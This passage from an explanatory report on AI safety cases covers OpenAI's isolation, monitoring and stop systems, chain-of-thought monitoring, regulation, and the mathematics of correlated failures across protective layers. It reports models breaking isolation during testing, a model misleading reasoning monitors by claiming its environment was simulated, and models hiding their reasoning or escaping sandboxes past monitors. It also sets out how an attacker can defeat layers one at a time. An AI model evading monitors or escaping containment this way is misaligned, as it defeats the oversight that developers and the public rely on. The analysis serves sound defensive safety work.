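If it works, the automatic pause addresses the gap exposed in September, but only when nobody acknowledges an alert. In September somebody acknowledged the alert within minutes, so the rules also need to settle who must stop a run once someone has acknowledged an alert. The dissent report could help prevent a paperwork exercise like the Nimrod safety case, but the report's author and every leader with a veto work for the company. Zinner asks whether a laboratory that has lost control of a model should decide alone when to try again. Under the British offshore regime, an independent regulator could forbid another attempt.

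### From research to public release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company combines its protections as a model moves from research to staff use and then to the public. The most detailed account is 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), in Japanese. The protections have four layers: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. OpenAI reviews the safety of both the model and its safeguards before each new stage.

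During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models offline, inside three nested barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model can do, a virtual machine separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring detects a connection, it alerts security staff and stops the work automatically.

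Research models need strict controls partly because they have not finished their safety training. OpenAI also uses them in larger groups than most customers would, such as the 10,000 agents it assigned to the Navier–Stokes problem. Training involves far more actions than people could check one by one.

Isolation protects much less once staff use a model for ordinary work, because the model may have access to the internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays past coding tasks to see how it behaves. OpenAI applies the same misuse classifiers to internal use as to public use. By default, an automatic reviewer also examines risky actions by coding agents and can refer them to the user. Monitoring focuses on signs that data is leaving the company without permission.

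For public release, OpenAI adds safety tests and publishes the results. Outside testers also examine its most capable models. After release, investigators look for misuse and misbehaviour across several accounts, which a classifier that checks one conversation at a time could miss.

Research work also has a central stop system. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts output if Control Room itself goes down. The system acts on the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into an experiment. The 35 seconds start only once a person or an automated system decides to stop the run, and in September that decision took about two and a half hours. If the alert had triggered Control Room directly, the run would have ended within about 16 minutes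 of the behaviour that set off the alert.

The protections support the four claims of a safety case as follows:

| Protection | Claim it supports | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training and tests | The model rarely errs | Test results that accompany public releases |
| Isolation | The stated conditions hold, and errors do less damage | Attacks by OpenAI's own models, and the failures of July and September |
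| Blocking | A monitor notices the danger, and the response is immediate | Test results that accompany public releases |
| Monitoring | A monitor notices errors or false conditions | Replayed incidents, the September alert and outside testing |
| Control Room | The response is fast enough | OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds |
| Safety reviews, continued testing and incident reports | All this stays true in service | Published incident reports |

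OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* includes, as part of its evidence for isolation, tests in which the company's strongest models searched for weaknesses in the barriers. These tests are more demanding than a checklist, but their value as evidence depends on the attacking models being at least as good at finding weaknesses as the models OpenAI wants to contain. Earlier results may not apply to a new model that is much more capable.

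To test its new monitoring safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases where a model misbehaved during internal use. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but a replay can include only failures that have already been found. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR found gaps in the monitoring in place in July. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

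### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this text together with the actions and raise an alarm. An action is often ambiguous on its own. For example, an agent that deletes a file may be tidying up or destroying evidence, and its reasoning may show which. The reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI now tests how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before release.

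This kind of monitor depends on the model writing down the reasoning that matters, and doing so accurately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that this written reasoning does not always reflect a model's motives accurately, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the three of its own incidents that it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Those that read the models' reasoning afterwards caught two of the cases but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. This was a common-cause failure, because the same biased reasoning that accompanied the attack also misled the monitors. A monitor that checked only for network connections would not have had this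 weakness.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. If the relationship continues, developers will find the problem hard to avoid, because better pretraining is one of the main ways to make models more capable.

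The AI Security Institute (December 2026) also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. Monitors that see only actions cannot fully replace monitors that read reasoning. In tests where the institute told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past an action-only monitor more often than earlier ones did.

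If agents gradually write down less of their reasoning, a monitor could become much less effective without any change in its measured accuracy. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents make 1,000 harmful attempts and reveal their intentions in writing in 900 of them. The monitor catches 95% of those 900 and half of the other 100, so it misses 95 of the 1,000. If a later model reveals its intentions in only 600 of 1,000 attempts, the same monitor misses 230. A developer who tested the monitor only on transcripts with revealing passages would still measure 95% and might not notice the decline.

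A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning can't necessarily do a whole day's work that way. An agent that works for 10 or 30 hours probably still has to write down much of its plan, so monitoring its reasoning should remain useful for long tasks for some time. A safety case that relies on this should include regular measurements of how much each new model can do without writing, and a limit at which the developer must strengthen its other protections. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

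### What the rules require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from their own internal use of a model, such as the model getting around their oversight. The law does not require a safety case for each model or continuous monitoring of agents.

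SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, and mostly covers death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in that results in stolen data but no injuries might not qualify.

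The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a safety case. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and when that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI has committed to reconsidering these reports for its most capable models at least every six months, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Signatories must also monitor these models after release and report serious incidents, with a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach due within five days.

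In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that explains how its practices match both sets of rules. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent oversight. It is unclear how much it covers the research stage, where the July and September failures happened. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face incident. The most specific requirements for training such models are therefore in OpenAI's own September guidelines, which the company can change.

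In November 2026 a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth*. As a committee report, it only advises the government, so it does not oblige developers to write safety cases, monitor their agents or report incidents.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, and supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. Any such rule would also need to cover the safety of the evaluations, because in both companies' July disclosures the models caused the damage while their developers were testing them.

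## When several protections add up

OpenAI's isolation failed twice in 2026 and its monitoring had gaps, so its safety argument depends on the two rarely failing at the same time. In most of the earlier cases, too, no single layer is reliable enough, and the safety case assumes that another layer will catch what the first one misses. The more often both layers fail on the same inputs, the less protection the second one adds.

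### The chance that two layers both fail

Suppose that layer A misses a share *p_A* of attacks and layer B misses a share *p_B*. The chance that both miss the same attack is

**P(both miss) = p_A × p_B + Cov(A, B)**

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the layers tend to miss the same attacks. It is zero if the layers miss attacks independently, and positive if an attack that gets past one is more likely to get past the other.

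If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness the layers share and always get past both, and that each layer misses about 5.3% of the rest, so its total miss rate is still 10%. If those other misses are independent, about 5.3% of all attacks get past both layers, roughly five times the original 1%. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would lower this only to 5.0%, compared with 0.1% if all three layers' misses were independent. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss 10%.

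Layers can also fail together without an obvious shared weakness, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs such teams might write that fail on input *x*. The chance that two independently written programs both fail on a random input *X* is

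**E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X))**

where E means the average over the inputs the system meets in use. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never exchange a word.

Two programs can fail together far more often than they would by chance. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which every program handles 99% of inputs correctly, but most programs fail on two rare kinds of input. An average program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but they actually both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. Adding the second program therefore prevents only about a third of the failures.

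Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that must use different methods. The covariance between the two methods' difficulty functions then replaces the variance, and this covariance can be negative if one method does well where the other does badly. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, but different methods should at least reduce the overlap in failures. This is why a text classifier is paired with a probe that reads a model's internal activity. However, if the second method is very different and much worse, the pair may be less reliable than two programs written with the better method.

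### Independence in the runway test

The three runway monitors missed errors almost independently. The detector erred on 20.2% of the ordinary images. The conditions monitor missed 77% of those errors, and the image and internal monitors each missed about 80%. Multiplying these rates predicts a residual hazard of 10.0%, close to the 10.5% that Dario and colleagues measured. Adding up the three separate safety gains would predict 7.5%, which is too low because errors caught by two monitors are counted twice.

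Independence alone doesn't show that monitors work well, since monitors that rejected images at random would also be independent. It also doesn't predict how they will perform when conditions change. In the tests on altered images, the image and internal monitors still missed errors almost independently within each type and severity of damage. For medium frosted blur, multiplication predicts a residual hazard of 27.6%, and the measured figure was 27.5%. But their miss rates changed. Together they missed 65% of the errors on ordinary images, 71% under medium frosted blur and 19% under medium fog. A safety case that used the figure for ordinary images would therefore underestimate the share of errors missed under the blur and overestimate it under the fog.

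A mixture of conditions can also make monitors' failures dependent. Suppose three monitors each catch 40% of the errors in one kind of weather, independently of one another, and none in another kind, and that half the errors occur in each. Every monitor catches 20% overall, roughly as in the runway test. If the monitors were independent overall, the three together would miss 51% of errors, but they miss 61%. Weather has the same effect here as difficulty does in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

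Some errors might get past all three runway monitors. If the detector drew its box around a taxiway that resembled a runway, the aircraft could be inside the landing cone, the brightness and edges could be normal, and the detector's internal values could look like those of a correct detection. At a new airport with many such taxiways, the monitors could stop being nearly independent.

### Causes that layers share

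Engineers reduce common-cause failures by looking for anything that two layers share, such as a power supply, a sensor, training data or an assumption. In a driverless car, the shared element is often perception. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss designs in which a separate safety program checks each manoeuvre the main software plans. If both programs use the same picture of the road and a pedestrian is missing from it, the safety program will approve a manoeuvre that hits the pedestrian.

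Separate sensors help only if the system combines them well. The Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other" as it switched between sensors, and it never correctly predicted her path.

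Keeping development teams separate also has drawbacks. Airbus used independently written software in the flight controls of its A320 family. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because separating the teams would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that expose mistakes in the requirements, and those mistakes would affect every version.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

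*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on independence. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

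Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 tests with more than one failure.

About half the faults involved two or more programs, including programs from different universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but gave wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases.

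Even so, Littlewood and colleagues report from the same data that systems in which three programs voted were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs. But some three-program systems were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is weak evidence about any particular system. Knight and Leveson also warn that the result comes from short programs for one problem, written by students, most of whom had little professional experience.

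Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and that people have started experimenting with them again. Versions written by the same model probably share more mistakes than the students' programs did, because they come from the same training.

### A simple layer that may be perfect

Multiplication is safe in one special case. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults. Channel B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may contain none. The result, as Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, restate it, is

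**P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is not perfect)**

If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B contains any fault, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The two numbers can be multiplied because whether B has a fault does not vary from one demand to the next. A hard input may make a faulty channel more likely to fail, but it cannot introduce a fault. The bound is cautious because it assumes that a faulty B would fail every time A does.

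The people who estimate the two numbers can still be wrong about both for the same reason, such as a misunderstanding of the hazard. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues address this dependence in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, assessors can allow for it with a bound that needs only three estimates. Even a 0.1% chance that one misunderstanding makes both channels useless raises the bound in the example from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

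Few monitors of learned models could plausibly be perfect, and SMIRK's autoencoder isn't. The check module for ACAS Xu is a better candidate, because it only looks up whether the current situation is on a list. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position and override the neural network if it steers the drone out. They also suggest changing the task to make such a guard possible, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track.

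Less reliable layers are still useful alongside a guard of this kind. A nuclear plant typically has a control system, a limitation system that acts early to keep the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system. The safety argument relies on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces how often the plant has to use it, which matters because emergency shutdowns are expensive and disruptive. A learned safety system in a car could similarly reduce how often a simple emergency brake is used, since the brake is too abrupt for everyday use.

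### What failure-free testing can prove

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* random trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so

**95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of failure-free trials**

After 3,000 successes in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 trials. For 99% confidence, Littlewood and colleagues give a requirement of 4,600 successes. They report that engineers completed a test of this kind for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. These figures hold only if the trials are a random sample of what the system will meet in use and the tester can recognise every failure.

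Road deaths are so rare that this test takes a very long time. American drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock at RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers. Waymo's fleet had driven about that far by June 2026, but with many versions of the software. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a corrected program as a new one, because a correction can introduce a new fault. At nearly four million miles a week, a single unchanged version would need about 16 months to show that it was no worse than human drivers, and about 13 years to show that it was ten times safer.

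Aircraft must meet a much stricter target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that it would take around 115,000 years to show this by testing alone, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Aviation engineers instead start with justified confidence in the design. If they are 95% confident that it contains no faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. They might test for 10,000 hours to support the first 100,000 hours of service, then use that experience to support the next period. Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk, but accepts it when the initial confidence is well founded. Initial confidence in a neural network usually isn't well founded, because nobody understands the design well enough.

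The same limit applies to catastrophic errors by AI agents. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without one, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 catastrophic errors in the first million tasks after release. If the true rate were one in a million, the tests would have had only a 1% chance of revealing an error.

### Why most alarms are false

When errors are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that a model makes one error in 10,000 outputs, and that its monitor catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct outputs. In a million outputs:

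| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 95 |
| Correct outputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct. For half to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 correct outputs.

When a model makes fewer errors, a larger share of its monitor's alarms are false, provided the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The runway monitors together caught 48% of errors and rejected 39% of correct results. The detector erred on a fifth of images, so 76% of the monitors' rejections were false. If it erred on only 1% of images and the monitors' rates stayed the same, almost 99% of rejections would be false. A pilot who had seen dozens of false alarms in a row might well ignore the next one, and the calculated safety gain would be lost.

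False alarms matter less if the response disrupts little, as in Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, where a first-stage alarm only triggers a second check. But an aircraft can't abandon 100 landings to avoid one bad position estimate. A second check reduces false alarms only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, so dependence between layers affects false alarms as well as missed errors.

### Accidents and attacks

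Average catch rates describe accidents, because fog and worn sensors don't search for a monitor's blind spots. An attacker does. Let *m_A*(*x*) and *m_B*(*x*) be the chances that layers A and B miss input *x*, with any remaining randomness independent. The relevant risks are then:

- **Accidents:** the average of m_A(x) × m_B(x) over the inputs that occur in use
- **Attacks:** the largest value of m_A(x) × m_B(x) that the attacker can find

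In the earlier example, 5.3% of attacks defeated both layers. An attacker who tries 20 unrelated attacks has about a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. If a successful attack exploits the shared weakness, it will keep working until somebody repairs the layers, so repeating it raises the attacker's success rate from 5.3% to 100%. Truly independent layers would only slow the attacker down, since 100 tries at a joint miss rate of 1% would still give a 63% chance of success.

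Attackers may also be able to defeat layers one at a time. Suppose one try in 100 gets past each of two layers, A and B. Getting past both by luck would take about 10,000 tries. But if the system's responses reveal which layer blocked a request, the attacker can find wording that defeats A, keep it, and then search for an addition that defeats B. This might take about 200 tries, provided the addition doesn't stop the original wording from working against A. A developer can make the search harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks the request, limiting the number of tries, and fixing weaknesses quickly.

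Accidents and attacks therefore call for different evidence. A large random sample of normal use is ideal for assessing accidents, but even a million harmless conversations prove almost nothing about attacks. For those, the developer needs proofs that cover every input in a region, or tests by skilled people and programs that can adapt to the complete system. An AI agent that looks for a way out of its test environment counts as an attacker, even if nobody intended it to attack anything.

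### Doubt about the argument itself

All these calculations depend on the argument behind them being sound. Suppose the estimated failure rate in a safety case is one in a million uses, but there is a 1% chance that one of the assumptions is false and the actual rate is one in 1,000. The overall chance of failure per use is then about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the assumption is false.

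One response is a multi-legged argument, which supports the same claim in two separate ways. For a collision-avoidance network, one leg might be a proof about the network and its surroundings, and the other a large set of simulated flights. If each leg has a 5% chance of being wrong and the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. But both might use the same model of how aircraft move, and a shared weakness makes joint failure more likely, just as it does for layers of protection. If the model has a 2% chance of being wrong, and an error in it would invalidate both legs, the chance that both fail is about 2.1%.

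Assurance 2.0, the approach that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, puts more weight on criticism. Each step should rest on an established theory, and reviewers should look for defeaters. The aim is an "indefeasible" argument, meaning one that no realistic new information would overturn. This is a demanding standard for a learned system, and reviewers can still overlook a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby still use numbers, expressing confidence that a system has no faults as a probability when they calculate how much testing it needs.

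*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper by Xiaofei Zhao, proposes that software assemble much of the safety argument from machine-readable assertions. Each assertion records a property, how it was measured, the result, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the exact model or data. Rules combine the assertions as developers build the system. In the paper's example, a chatbot relies on 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate. When developers add 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate, the software calculates a combined accuracy of 92%. If monitoring later finds that more than 3% of the chatbot's answers contain factual errors, the software alerts engineers, and above 4% it restores the previous version.

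The fingerprints are valuable because they keep a developer from mistakenly relying on a test of an older model. The combining rules are riskier. The 92% accuracy figure holds only if users draw on all the documents equally. If they mostly ask about the new ones, accuracy will be closer to 80%.

Zhao also suggests a "conservative" rule that gives two voting models the lower of their robustness scores, so a pair with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 gets 0.6. But if the scores are the shares of attacks each model withstands, and the system needs both models to be right, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, depending on how often the models fail on the same attacks. The rule ignores this overlap and gives the best case. Zhao acknowledges that the method works best for evidence that is certain and easy to measure, and proposes signed expert reviews for other evidence.

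A more general objection to putting numbers on confidence is that a single safety case offers no way to check whether "95% confident" was right, whereas an engineer can check a failure rate against later failures. A precise figure can also look like a measurement and discourage people from questioning the assumptions behind it. But refusing to estimate doubt amounts to treating it as zero, and even rough numbers can show where more work would help. In the example with the doubtful assumption, another year of successful testing might halve the one-in-a-million figure, but if the tests relied on the same assumption, the overall risk would fall by less than 5%.
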